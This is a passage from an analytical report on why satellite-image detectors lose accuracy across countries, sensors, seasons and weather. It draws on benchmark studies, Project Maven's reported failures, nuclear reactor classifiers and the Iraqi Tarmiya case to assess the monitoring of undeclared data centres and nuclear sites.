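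Image resolution may also have hurt the French model in Texas. A house ten metres wide spans 50 pixels in the French and New Zealand images, which have 20-centimetre pixels, but only 20 pixels in the Texan images, which have 50-centimetre pixels. Resolution can't be the full explanation, though, because the model from Christchurch performed almost as well despite the same difference in resolution.

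A larger comparison supports the finding that transfer can be much easier in one direction than in the other. *A large-scale climate-aware satellite image dataset for domain adaptive land-cover semantic segmentation* (2026) reports a test on OpenEarthMap, a global dataset for labelling each pixel by land-cover type. A model was trained on each of six continents and tested on all six, with scores given as IoU averaged over the land-cover types, on a scale of 0 to 100. On every continent, the local model scored highest, and the worst foreign model scored 17 to 26 points lower. The model trained in Europe scored 51.2 in Oceania, close to the local model's 55.9. The model trained in Oceania scored only 30.4 in Europe, compared with the local model's 53.1. Since all the images come from one dataset with one set of categories, different labelling rules are less likely to explain the gaps here than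 in the French study.

### Predicting the loss from the distance between regions

Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to predict these losses before anyone trains a model. Their method, GeoSpOT, treats a country as a collection of images with known locations and calculates how hard it is to match one country's collection with another's. In its simplest form, the cost of pairing image x at location ℓ in the source country with image x′ at location ℓ′ in the target country is:

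cost = λ · d_image(x, x′) + (1 − λ) · d_location(ℓ, ℓ′)

d_image measures how different the two images are, using numerical summaries (embeddings) from a pretrained network. d_location does the same for the places, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each. The distance between the countries is the average weighted difference under the matching that makes this average smallest. Finding that matching is an optimal transport problem.

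Suppose the source country has one suburb and one farm, and pairing two suburbs gives a mismatch of 0.1, two farms 0.2, and a suburb with a farm 0.8. If the target country also has one suburb and one farm, the lowest average mismatch is (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. If it has two suburbs, the farm must be paired with one of them, and the average is (0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.45. The distance between the countries therefore increases when the mix of places changes, even if suburbs look the same in both.

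Zhang and colleagues measured d_location in two ways: by physical distance over the Earth's surface, and with GeoCLIP, a model trained to match coordinates with Flickr photographs. With GeoCLIP, two distant places can count as close if they tend to look alike. The GeoCLIP measure needs only coordinates, not images from the target country.

They then trained models on images from 25 countries in FMoW-WILDS, ignoring changes over time, and compared the distance between each pair of countries with the transfer penalty. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ordering the pairs by distance also ordered them by penalty.

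| Distance based on | Rank correlation with the penalty | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Physical distance | 0.24 | 9% |
| Image embeddings | 0.46 | 14% |
| GeoCLIP locations | 0.65 | 41% |
| Image embeddings and GeoCLIP locations | 0.62 | 29% |

The best version is clearly more useful than a map, but it leaves 59% of the variation unexplained. A monitor could use it to guess in which of several countries a detector will perform worst, though not to predict a specific recall, such as about 0.7, for any one country. On GeoDE, a collection of everyday photographs from 19 countries, the correlation never exceeded 0.38.

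The distances can also guide the choice of training data. In an experiment with Flickr photographs, limited to 2,000 training images, choosing source countries by their distance to the target worked better than choosing at random. For Brazil, the method selected Argentina and Colombia but also France and Portugal. Adding more countries didn't always help. When the target was the United States, spreading the same 2,000 images over more source countries reduced accuracy, which suggests that a few countries that resemble the target can be better than a wide selection.

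### What differs between countries

Al-Emadi and colleagues list landscape, climate, architectural style, economic development and settlement patterns as sources of the shift, and *CoDEx* (2025) gives a similar list. In an overhead image, these appear as differences in roof materials and shapes, plot sizes, the spacing of buildings, and the colour of soil and vegetation. Building codes may matter too, for example if they require a wall around electrical equipment or a wide gap between neighbouring buildings. None of these studies varies one factor while holding the others fixed, so a monitor can't use them to work out how much each contributes. Panev and colleagues similarly criticise common adaptation methods for treating domain shift as a single phenomenon rather than separating its causes.

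*GeoNet* (2023), a study of ordinary photographs from the United States, Asia and Africa, distinguishes context shift, a change in the surroundings, from design shift, a change in the object itself. A data centre of familiar design in an unfamiliar desert is an example of context shift, while one with an unfamiliar roof and an enclosed substation is an example of design shift. As with snow-covered sites, a monitor can prepare for context shift without knowing the design of a secret site, in this case by collecting images of the target country's deserts, towns and factories.

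Detectors may be sensitive to surroundings partly because they rely on texture. *BELDE* (2026), which introduces a European land-cover dataset, found that every family of models it tested lost accuracy in new regions. It concludes that models using only visible colours depend heavily on the textures and spatial patterns of the regions they trained on. Large transformer models varied more between training runs than small ones did, so a monitor can't count on a bigger model to solve the problem.

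Countries also draw their maps differently. Developers often take labels from official maps because drawing them by hand is slow, and national agencies may disagree about whether a greenhouse, a shed or a half-finished hall counts as a building. A detector trained on one agency's labels learns that agency's conventions along with the appearance of buildings. When it is tested against another country's labels, some of its apparent errors will come from differences between the two agencies' conventions.

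### Inconsistent labels and harder test sets

Much of the measured loss when a detector moves to a new country may have little to do with how well it recognises things. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) shows how difficult it can be to tell. A model trained on US farmland had an overall accuracy of 0.646 there and 0.402 in the region farthest from its training data. But the researchers had to score each region against a different reference map, so any mistakes or unusual categories in a map counted against the model. On measures that give every crop equal weight, the lowest scores came from the comparison with Canada's map, even though Canada borders the United States.

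Labelling may also explain some of the puzzling results in the French study. The French labels count both new and demolished buildings as changes, while the Texan labels focus on construction. If half of the changed pixels in a test set came from demolitions, a model that perfectly marked only new buildings would have an IoU of 0.5 on labels that count both, and a model that perfectly marked both would have an IoU of 0.5 on labels that count only construction. Differences in definition can therefore reduce scores equally in both directions, which fits the scores of 0.30 between France and Texas. Moubane didn't test this explanation, and it would not account for the whole drop.

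A harder test set can also make a detector seem to transfer badly. *Delineate Anything Flow* (2025) describes a model that traces the boundaries of farm fields. The researchers trained it on images from nine European countries and tested it on 100 countries worldwide. On a scale of 0 to 1, its mAP at an IoU level of 0.50 was 0.332 in Europe, 0.317 in North America and 0.314 in Latin America, so it did almost as well in the Americas, where it had no training images, as in Europe. It scored 0.251 in Africa and 0.161 in Asia and Oceania, which the researchers attribute to small, fragmented fields with faint boundaries. Such fields are probably harder to trace, but without a locally trained model for comparison, the researchers can't rule out that European training also lowered the scores.

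The flood and land-cover experiments are less vulnerable to both objections because they compare local and foreign models on the same test images, and each uses one dataset with one set of categories. The losses are still large, at about half or more in the flood experiment and 17 to 26 points for the worst foreign model on each continent. The labels could still be less accurate in some places than in others. Al-Emadi and colleagues suspect this for Hurricane Matthew, where even the locally trained detectors scored below 4. Uneven label accuracy makes the exact size of a loss uncertain, but it is unlikely to explain why local models score higher so consistently.

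### From ordinary buildings to strategic sites

These experiments are good evidence against assuming that a detector will work as well abroad as at home. They are much weaker evidence about how many secret facilities it would miss, partly because the benchmarks leave out the rarest targets. For their climate-zone dataset, Al-Emadi and colleagues began with 60 object classes and kept only the 16 that had at least 30 examples in every zone. Zhang and colleagues restricted FMoW-WILDS to 25 countries with plenty of training images across most categories. Both decisions make the measurements more reliable, but the sites a monitor is looking for might be too rare to pass such a filter, and they might be in a country with too few images to pass it.

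A distance between countries has the same limitation. In the invented country from the start of the report, 50 of the 100,000 tiles hold a site. If the difference between paired tiles is scored from 0 to 1, replacing those 50 sites with completely unfamiliar designs could change the optimal-transport distance by at most 0.0005. The distance would look the same to a monitor whether the detector could recognise all of the sites or none.

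It isn't clear whether the losses would be larger or smaller for strategic sites than for houses. Large industrial facilities may use similar equipment from the same manufacturers, which could make them look more alike across countries than houses do. But a government can choose an unusual design for a handful of sites, whereas millions of houses tend to follow local habits. A 50% loss on flooded buildings therefore can't be used as an upper or lower bound on the loss for a data centre or a weapons plant.

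A monitor could better estimate how well its detector would find undeclared sites in the target country by testing it on declared sites there. The two kinds of site would have the same soil, vegetation and ordinary buildings, though not necessarily the same design.

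## Changes of sensor, viewing angle, season and terrain

A detector can also fail in the country that supplied its training images, because a building looks different in images from another satellite or another month. A monitor can prepare for these changes more easily than for foreign architecture, since it can often choose the satellite and wait for better weather. The US military used detectors without such preparation, and their success rate reportedly fell by more than half when it moved them from Afghanistan to the Philippines.

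### How one building changes from image to image

A two-metre-wide cooling unit beside a data hall spans about seven pixels in an image with 30-centimetre pixels, which may be enough to show the round fan on top. With 50-centimetre pixels it spans four, and with ten-metre pixels a whole row of units merges into the ground beside it. A model that learned to identify the units by their fans in 30-centimetre images may fail at 50 centimetres, even if an analyst can still make out the units. Developers can shrink sharp training images to match coarse ones, but they can't restore detail that a coarse image never recorded.

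Satellite cameras also differ in the bands of light they record. Many record near-infrared as well as red, green and blue. Healthy leaves reflect near-infrared light strongly, so a forest that looks dark in ordinary colour is one of the brightest things in a near-infrared image. A model built for three colour channels will usually accept near-infrared, red and green in place of red, green and blue without an error, but the patterns of brightness it learned no longer apply.

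Satellites often look sideways to photograph a place sooner, which makes buildings appear to lean away from the satellite. At a viewing angle θ from the vertical, the roof of a building of height h shifts by h · tan θ, exposing one wall and hiding the ground behind the opposite one. Each pixel also covers more ground. In radar images, buildings appear to lean towards the satellite, because radar places objects by their distance from it. The edge of the roof is closer to the satellite than the foot of the wall, so its echo arrives first and the roof appears shifted by h / tan θ. The table gives the effects for the 20-metre hall, assuming flat ground and ignoring the Earth's curvature.

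| Angle from vertical | Ground covered by a 50 cm pixel, along the line of sight | Roof shift in a photograph (away from satellite) | Roof shift in a radar image (towards satellite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 57 cm | 7 m | 55 m |
| 30° | 67 cm | 12 m | 35 m |
| 45° | 100 cm | 20 m | 20 m |

At 30 degrees, the hall would block a camera's view of a row of cooling units along its far wall. The radar image also differs from the camera image in brightness. Calm water and smooth asphalt reflect the pulse away from the satellite and look dark, while the corner between a wall and the ground sends the pulse back and forms a bright line. Paint makes almost no difference, so a white roof and a black one can look the same.

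In photographs, shadows change with the season. A building of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan e, where e is the sun's height above the horizon in degrees. At 50 degrees north, near the latitude of Kyiv, the noon sun is about 63 degrees above the horizon in late June and 17 degrees in late December. The noon shadow of a hall 20 metres high therefore grows from about 10 metres to about 67 metres, and may cover equipment on the hall's north side.

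Fresh snow reflects most of the visible light that reaches it, while asphalt reflects roughly a tenth. Roads and yards that are among the darkest parts of a summer image can therefore become the brightest in winter, and the edge between a pale roof and the ground may disappear. Warm equipment may melt patches of snow, which is a useful clue for analysts but is absent from summer training images. Bare branches in winter can also expose a site that leaves hide in summer.

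Haze dims the light from the ground and adds scattered light of its own. A common approximation is:

observed brightness = t · true brightness + (1 − t) · haze brightness

Here t is the share of light that gets through the haze. Suppose a roof has a brightness of 0.5 and the asphalt around it 0.1. If half the light gets through and the haze has a brightness of 0.6, the camera records 0.55 and 0.35, so the contrast falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Because the formula is simple, developers can add artificial haze to clear training images with almost no effort.

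### Weather in a simulated city

*Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of weather under controlled conditions, using images of a simulated city taken from above by a virtual drone. Its dataset, MDS-A, has six training sets of 1,000 images. One has clear weather, and the others each have one intense effect: snow, dust, falling maple leaves, rain or fog. The researchers trained the same kind of detector on each set to find pedestrians, vehicles, vegetation and construction. They tested every detector on 100 new images with the weather it was trained on, and on three larger sets that mixed several kinds of weather, often at high intensity.

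| Training weather | Recall in the same weather | Recall, mixed set 1 | Recall, mixed set 2 | Recall, mixed set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Snow | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Dust | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Maple leaves | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Rain | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Fog | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The detector trained in clear weather missed 38% of objects in clear weather and 65% to 86% in the mixed sets. On the same mixed images, it found between a third and a half fewer objects than the best of the other detectors. The clear images contained more labelled objects than any other set, so it was not short of training data. Testing in familiar weather would not have revealed the weakness, because the clear and fog detectors each had a recall of 0.62 in the weather they were trained in.

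Whether a detector had trained on bad weather mattered much more than which kind it had trained on. In the first two mixed sets, the five bad-weather detectors were within two percentage points of one another. This may be partly because each detector's training images also contained low levels of the other effects. A developer who doesn't know what weather to expect may therefore gain a lot from adding several kinds of artificial weather to the training images.

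The fall from the second column to the others is harder to interpret, because the mixed sets are probably more difficult for any detector and Ngu and colleagues didn't train one on mixed weather for comparison. In the second mixed set, all five bad-weather detectors reached only about 0.25, perhaps because the weather hid many of the objects completely. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of a single factor such as snow, since no test changed only one kind of weather.

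Ngu and colleagues also tried to repair the detectors with rules that discard suspicious detections, for example when a pedestrian overlaps a vehicle. For the clear-weather detector on the first mixed set, this raised precision from 0.35 to 0.62 but lowered recall from 0.27 to 0.25. Such rules save analysts time, but they can't recover missed objects because they only remove detections.

### Generated images as a test

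Panev and colleagues used an image generator, Google's Imagen 3, to make test images that are hard to collect in reality. They asked for aerial views with particular combinations of scene, season and weather, then had the generator edit some of them to change only one attribute. The 5,453 images covered 304 combinations, an average of 18 images each. Collecting real labelled images for every combination would be far more expensive, and rare targets may never appear under most of them.

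They trained three types of vehicle detector on each of three real datasets and ran all nine resulting detectors on the generated images. All nine scored more than a percentage point below their own averages on urban scenes, seven did on industrial scenes, and only two did on desert scenes. Deserts are therefore not especially difficult in general, and how much trouble a detector has with desert or jungle depends on its training data.

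The researchers then added real images of the weak scenes to the training data, and eight of the nine detectors improved noticeably. One detector, first trained on about 147,000 aerial images, improved from an average precision of 81.6 to 95.0 with about 4,300 added images of Miami and Los Angeles. When they added the same number of images from unrelated collections to one of the training sets, two of the three detector types got worse in most scenes.

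These gains come from tests on generated images, which may be easier than real ones, so a monitor shouldn't expect the same 13 points in the field. The images varied in season and weather, but Panev and colleagues reported results mainly by scene type. Their study therefore supports this way of finding weaknesses but doesn't estimate how much snow or haze lowers recall.

### Project Maven outside the Middle East

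The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It trained the first models largely on footage from the Middle East because American drones were flying there. Most public detail about the models' performance comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book on the programme prompted The Wire China's *Katrina Manson on How AI is Changing the Nature of War* (2026).

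The first models struggled even in dry terrain. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of their detections in Somalia were wrong. The software examined each video frame separately, so the mark on an object flickered as the model found it in one frame and lost it in the next. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says the flickering distracted the analysts, who soon stopped using the software. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, adds that the software labelled clouds as school buses and, a year later in Afghanistan, trees as people.

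The Maven models did improve, and in Somalia one spotted a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. By the time their success rate in Afghanistan reached 70%, they were useful there. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the rate dropped to 30% in the Philippines, and Manson told The Wire China it was 30% or lower. People there stood in front of dense green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground, and she added that the objects were different too. The drop therefore reflects changes in both terrain and targets, and her account does not separate their effects.

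### Snow and damaged tanks in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Maven models had to process images of snow and Russian armour. According to Manson's interview with The Wire China, they failed to recognise tanks and couldn't detect when a tank had lost its turret, so they were no use for assessing damage. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

Snow changes a tank's surroundings, whereas losing the turret removes the round shape and long barrel that make the tank recognisable from above. If the training data had no wrecked tanks, the turretless ones were a case of missing support, as defined earlier, and more winter images of intact tanks would not have helped. A half-built data centre could cause the same problem for a model trained only on finished ones.

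To collect new images for retraining, the US military obtained more satellite coverage and photographed the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes officials calling Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division to demand better models, which the companies retrained overnight. The models' scores began to rise again, though Manson told The Wire China that the recovery took time. By May, Kraus writes, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently sending the Ukrainians the locations of possible targets, and on its busiest day it sent 267.

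That is good evidence that retraining helped, but it doesn't show by how much. The snow around Kyiv would have melted by May, so the change of season may explain some of the recovery. The number of targets is also a poor measure of the detectors, because the Maven Smart System combines their output with other intelligence. No published score compares the old and new models on the same images.

False alarms remained a problem even after the models had adapted. Long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven produced ten wrong detections per square kilometre, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, one pass over a country of 100,000 square kilometres would produce a million false alarms. An analyst who spent 30 seconds on each would need about four working years to clear them. A detector for large buildings should do much better, since far fewer objects in a landscape resemble a data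 hall than resemble a vehicle. Still, the figure shows how false alarms could prevent a monitor from using a low threshold.

The repair in Ukraine also depended on a supply of examples that a monitor may not have. Training one Maven model could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and the tank column provided many vehicles of the right kind, in the right weather, on a public road at a well-known location. A monitor would have no comparable source of images for a secret design, because undeclared sites are not concentrated in one well-known place.

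Collecting data in advance can be difficult even for a military. When the Maven team wanted to build a detector for submarines, it found that the Navy wiped its patrol aircraft's hard drives after every mission. The team eventually got the data despite some resistance from the Navy. An inspectorate that might need winter or radar images of known facilities would have a similar reason to start an archive early.

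### Accuracy figures from 2024 and later

The most widely repeated accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, cited by Air Force Times. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. There is no accompanying figure for analysts in those conditions, so the drop can't be divided between domain shift and images that are hard for anyone. If analysts also fell to 40%, for example, most of the loss would come from information missing from the images, and new training data would do little to fix that.

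The 84% figure also calls for caution. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to judge its models partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Someone may have measured one later, but the available accounts don't explain how, or whether people and software were tested on the same images.

Manson's more recent reporting covers ships but gives no new overall percentage. In 2023 the military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and the resulting models could recognise a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In June 2026, however, Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be", despite the enormous amount of data. One cause was spray on the lens of a single-camera drone boat, which could make the software lose track of a ship. Collecting more clean images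 would not necessarily solve that. The developers might do better to include images taken through wet lenses, or to add a second camera.

### The Air Force's change of angle

An older US Air Force test includes the model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported in December 2021 on a talk about the test by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. The experimental model first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with an oblique view. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Its accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent", while its confidence was 90%.

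A large drop in accuracy is plausible because a vertical view shows little more than a narrow outline, while an oblique view shows the side of a missile and its launcher. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. Simpson blamed the training data, but his account doesn't show which change reduced accuracy the most.

The gap between 25% and 90% is arguably more serious than the low accuracy. If the 90% was an average score, an analyst would have expected about 90 of every 100 detections to be right, when only about 25 were. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 might have removed few of the errors. The model could also be overconfident that a tile is empty, and if it gave a missile a score of 0.02, even a very low threshold would miss it.

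The earlier point that a well-calibrated score stays calibrated under covariate shift holds only if the score matches the true probability for each kind of image. A model can't reliably learn that probability for a view it has never seen, and good calibration on familiar images is no evidence that it has. Developers therefore try to add a separate warning for unfamiliar images.

### From military targets to buildings

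The military figures all show the same direction of effect, but they are weak evidence of its size. Most of them trace back to one reporter, Manson, so the interviews and book reviews aren't independent confirmation. Kraus praises her neutrality but wonders whether her sources sometimes gave her a curated view. The people who built Maven had little reason to exaggerate its failures in the Philippines, but more reason to emphasise the recovery in Ukraine, which reflects well on them.

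Nearly all of these reports also leave "accuracy" undefined. Suppose an area contains 100 tanks. A detector that raises 40 alarms, 30 of them correct, has a recall of 30% and a precision of 75%. Another that raises 300 alarms, 90 of them correct, has a recall of 90% and a precision of 30%. A news report could call either one "30 percent accurate", yet a monitor could work with the second and would miss most of the tanks with the first. The early figure from Somalia clearly concerns precision, because it counts wrong detections. Manson's remarks that the models couldn't recognise things in the Philippines and Ukraine suggest low recall but don't establish it.

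Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Some of the drop in detection accuracy in war may therefore come from concealment as well as from snow or terrain.

Buildings should at least be easier to detect than tanks because they are larger. A tank's hull, about seven metres by three and a half, covers 14 by 7 pixels in an image with 50-centimetre pixels, and a little snow or haze can blur it into the background. A hall 200 metres long and 60 metres wide covers 400 by 120 pixels. But the hall may differ visibly from a warehouse only in its cooling units, which are smaller than a tank and just as easy to miss.

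Buildings also stay where they are, so a monitor can photograph them again in another season. Suppose that 20% of a country's data centres have a design the detector never recognises, and that it finds each of the others in half of the images, depending on the snow, the sun and the viewing angle. Recall from one image is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If conditions vary independently between images, the chance of missing a recognisable site in all of four images is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so recall after four images is 0.8 × 0.94 = 0.75. There would also be up to four times as many false alarms. More images would bring recall closer to 0.80 but never above it, because a change of season doesn't help with a design the detector can't recognise.

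## Nuclear sites: few examples and unexpected designs

Repeated images of a site don't help if a detector can't recognise its design, which is especially likely with nuclear facilities. The nuclear fuel cycle includes uranium mines, conversion plants that turn uranium into a gas, enrichment plants that raise the share of the isotope uranium-235, fuel factories and reactors. The world has a few hundred power reactors and far fewer enrichment plants. One of the vehicle detectors in the previous section learned from about 147,000 images, while a detector for enrichment plants would have at most a few dozen sites to learn from. Governments built those sites decades apart, using different technologies.

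### Idaho's reactor classifier

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has published some of the most detailed work on finding nuclear sites with machine learning. In *A Review on the State of the Art of Machine Learning*, Elliott, Shields and Trevino (2022) collected the coordinates of all 330 known reactor sites. They used images from three Maxar satellites, with pixels between 0.41 and 1.8 metres across, but had no usable image for 19 sites. In a preliminary test, their model had an average accuracy of 86%.

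By October 2022 the collection had grown to 338 reactors and 242 usable sites. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis for Critical Infrastructure*, Elliott (2022) reported that the model identified reactors correctly 98% of the time when choosing among reactors, hydroelectric dams, gas-fired power plants and substations. It confused reactors with dams in about 1% of cases and with substations in about 2%.

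The only information about how Elliott split the data is a chart label, "Average Accuracy K of Five", which probably refers to five-fold cross-validation. In this method, developers divide the images into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until every part has been the test set. If they divide the images at random, nearly every plant in the test set will have others from the same country in the training set. To measure transfer to a new country, they would have to hold back all the sites in one country, and neither the paper nor the slides report such a test.

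A model that scores 98% could also miss every site with a particular unusual design. If the test covered each of the 242 sites once, the model missed about five, and those five could be the only examples of that design. Elliott and colleagues were building a second model, which draws boxes around objects, and they acknowledge that it struggles with new or unusual configurations. They planned to add synthetic images of nuclear plants because real ones were scarce.

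Choosing among four kinds of facility is also much easier than searching a country. Most tiles in a real search show farms, houses or factories, and a model with only these four classes has to assign each tile to one of them. In a country with 20 reactor sites and 10,000 substations, a model that mislabelled 1% of the substations as reactors would raise 100 false alarms from the substations alone. In the slides, Elliott describes the results as encouraging but calls for rigorous testing.

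It is also unclear where the images of dams, gas plants and substations came from. In the conference abstract for their paper, Elliott and colleagues describe existing work on infrastructure "across the USA". If the images of these three classes were American while the reactor images came from many countries, the model could score well by using signs of a foreign landscape to identify reactors. The slides, however, describe the study as groundwork for detecting known plants in the United States. If the 98% covers only American reactors, the model could not have used this shortcut, but the figure is no evidence of how it performs abroad.

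An explanation map can help reveal shortcuts. The Idaho team used a method called LIME, which divides an image into patches, hides different combinations of them and records how the model's score changes. It then fits a simple equation:

score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if hidden, and the weight wᵢ estimates how much the patch raises or lowers the score. Elliott and colleagues published a map of a plant in Minnesota in which blue patches count towards the model's answer and red patches count against it. They don't discuss whether the blue patches cover the reactor buildings or their surroundings, which a monitor would want to know. One map of an American plant also can't show which features the model would use at an unfamiliar site.

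### From reactors to the rest of the fuel cycle

The Idaho team planned similar models for enrichment plants and fuel factories but had not built them by the time of the paper. Avalos (2023), in a workshop presentation on classifying several kinds of fuel-cycle site, reported that standard neural networks reached only about 40–50% accuracy. Guessing among five equally common classes would give 20%, so the networks did better than chance. Avalos found the results hard to trust with fewer than 500 images, and the small number of conversion facilities limited the data further. The task differs too much from Idaho's for a direct comparison, but the gap in accuracy is consistent with reactors being among the easier fuel-cycle sites to recognise.

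One way to work around the shortage of nuclear examples is to detect buildings of any kind and leave analysts to work out what they are for. But building-detection models have mostly focused on cities. In *Semantic Segmentation with Deep Learning for Safeguards Imagery* (2022), Larson and Laffite, who both worked at the IAEA, found such models harder to apply to fuel-cycle facilities, whose buildings vary so much in size and type. A city model's training data may include thousands of houses and offices but few reactor domes or very long process halls.

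Larson and Laffite's own system labels buildings, roads and water in medium-resolution images from satellites that revisit sites often. Analysts can compare the changes it finds with what a state has declared. A building detector is sensible here because the IAEA already knows where the facility is, so an unexplained new building is informative even if the model can't identify its purpose. In a search of a whole country, most new buildings would be irrelevant.

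Han, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation*, adapted a building-extraction model to nuclear sites. They trained it on images of well-known nuclear complexes combined with an open dataset, then tested it on nuclear facilities in other images. The model extracted most of the structures of interest, with some false positives, and worked in distinct and complex surroundings. This suggests that a modest number of relevant examples can make a general building-extraction model more useful at nuclear sites.

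They checked its output both pixel by pixel and building by building, and the two measures can differ widely. If a site has one hall of 12,000 pixels and ten sheds of 100 pixels each, a model that finds only the hall has a recall of 92% by pixel but 9% by building. The small buildings may matter most to an inspector, for example if they contain pumps or transformers.

Neither measure shows whether the model can distinguish a nuclear site from other industrial sites, because every test image contained a nuclear facility. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) explains that this is hard because the visible signs of weapons work are subtle, vary between facilities, and are often deliberately hidden. At the time, there was no automatic way to tell whether a site was making weapons.

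### Training on sites that someone has already found

A monitor can only train a detector on sites it knows about. Some are declared sites, whose owners usually had no reason to hide them. The rest are secret sites that somebody discovered, and the ones that are easiest to discover will be over-represented among them. Let k be 1 if the monitor knows about a site and 0 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule:

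p(x | y=1, k=1) = p(x | y=1) · P(k=1 | x, y=1) / P(k=1 | y=1)

The left side is the distribution of sites available for training. It equals the distribution of all sites, reweighted by the probability that the monitor knows about a site that looks like x, divided by the average probability across all sites. If nobody discovers a certain design, its weight is zero and the training set contains no examples of it. This form of missing support affects the sites that a monitor most needs to find.

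In a hypothetical example, states have built 100 secret sites, 50 conspicuous and 50 inconspicuous. Analysts have discovered 80% of the conspicuous sites and 10% of the inconspicuous ones. The detector has a recall of 0.90 on conspicuous sites and 0.20 on inconspicuous ones.

| | Conspicuous sites | Inconspicuous sites | Detector's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All secret sites | 50 | 50 | 0.55 |
| Already discovered | 40 | 5 | 0.82 |
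| Still hidden | 10 | 45 | 0.33 |

The monitor can measure only the recall of 0.82, even if it tests the detector on sites that it held back from training. The problem also gets worse as the detector finds more sites. If it finds 18 of the hidden sites, nine of each kind, only one of the remaining 37 is conspicuous, and the same detector would have a recall of about 0.22 on those 37. The nine newly found inconspicuous sites would be very useful for retraining, though, since the monitor previously had only five.

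The bias is smaller for sites discovered through sources other than imagery. Hansen's *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation* (2011), a paper for the French institute Ifri, describes several such cases. An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, although US intelligence had been watching construction there since 2001. Western agencies learned the details of Libya's programme by penetrating the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. A defector or an intercepted shipment can reveal a site even if it looks ordinary from above, so images of sites found this way may be the most valuable for training.

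The training set will consist mainly of declared facilities, which may have a different purpose from secret ones. Power reactors need generators and a connection to the grid, while a reactor that makes plutonium for weapons may need neither. Hansen reports that the building Israel destroyed in Syria in 2007 could have been a small gas-cooled reactor similar to one in North Korea. A detector trained on large power plants could score perfectly on declared reactors and still miss a building like that.

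### Iraq's calutrons

Human analysts faced a similar problem before anyone used machine learning for this work. Iraq began exploring electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) in 1982, after Israel had bombed its Osirak reactor. The United States had used the same method to enrich uranium for its first atomic bombs in the 1940s, in machines called calutrons. A calutron fires a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends their path into a curve. For atoms with mass m, charge q and accelerating voltage V in a field of strength B, the radius is:

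r = √(2mV/q) / B

Uranium-238 is about 1.3% heavier than uranium-235, so its beam follows a curve with a radius about 0.64% larger. With a radius of one metre, the two beams land about 13 millimetres apart after half a circle, and the machine collects them separately. Each machine produces very little, so a weapons programme needs many of them, with huge magnets and a great deal of electricity.

The main production site was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), describe it from their experience on the inspection teams. Its largest process building measured about 80 by 120 metres and had room for 70 machines, and two buildings beside it held more than a hundred one-megawatt transformers. Davis and Kay estimated that the site could have made 15–30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year at full output, enough for one or two bombs.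 Eight machines were running when the Gulf War began in January 1991.

US analysts noticed Tarmiya during the war but identified it as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory. (Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas.) Early in the war, an American aircraft diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment, which convinced the military that the site was important. Bombers later destroyed both Tarmiya and a site with identical buildings at Ash Sharqat. Inspectors worked out what the buildings were for only after the war, with help from a defector who described a huge electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) project.

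Tarmiya lacked some of the usual signs of a secret weapons plant. It had no visible air defences or rings of fences because the surrounding area was a military exclusion zone. The Federation of American Scientists adds that it had no visible electrical capacity because an underground cable supplied it from a substation several kilometres away. Davis and Kay also describe the cable but mention a 175-megawatt substation on the site, so the power supply may have been easier to see than the Federation's account suggests.

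Tarmiya was one of many sites that the coalition didn't recognise. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the target list of 16 January 1991 had only two nuclear-related targets, while inspectors later uncovered more than 20 sites. Analysts may have suspected some sites that never became targets. The *Case Study* of Iraq (2005), by a US presidential commission on intelligence failures, reports that analysts had not detected a coordinated weapons programme by November 1990, so the official forecast was that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s.

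### Whether analysts expected the wrong technology

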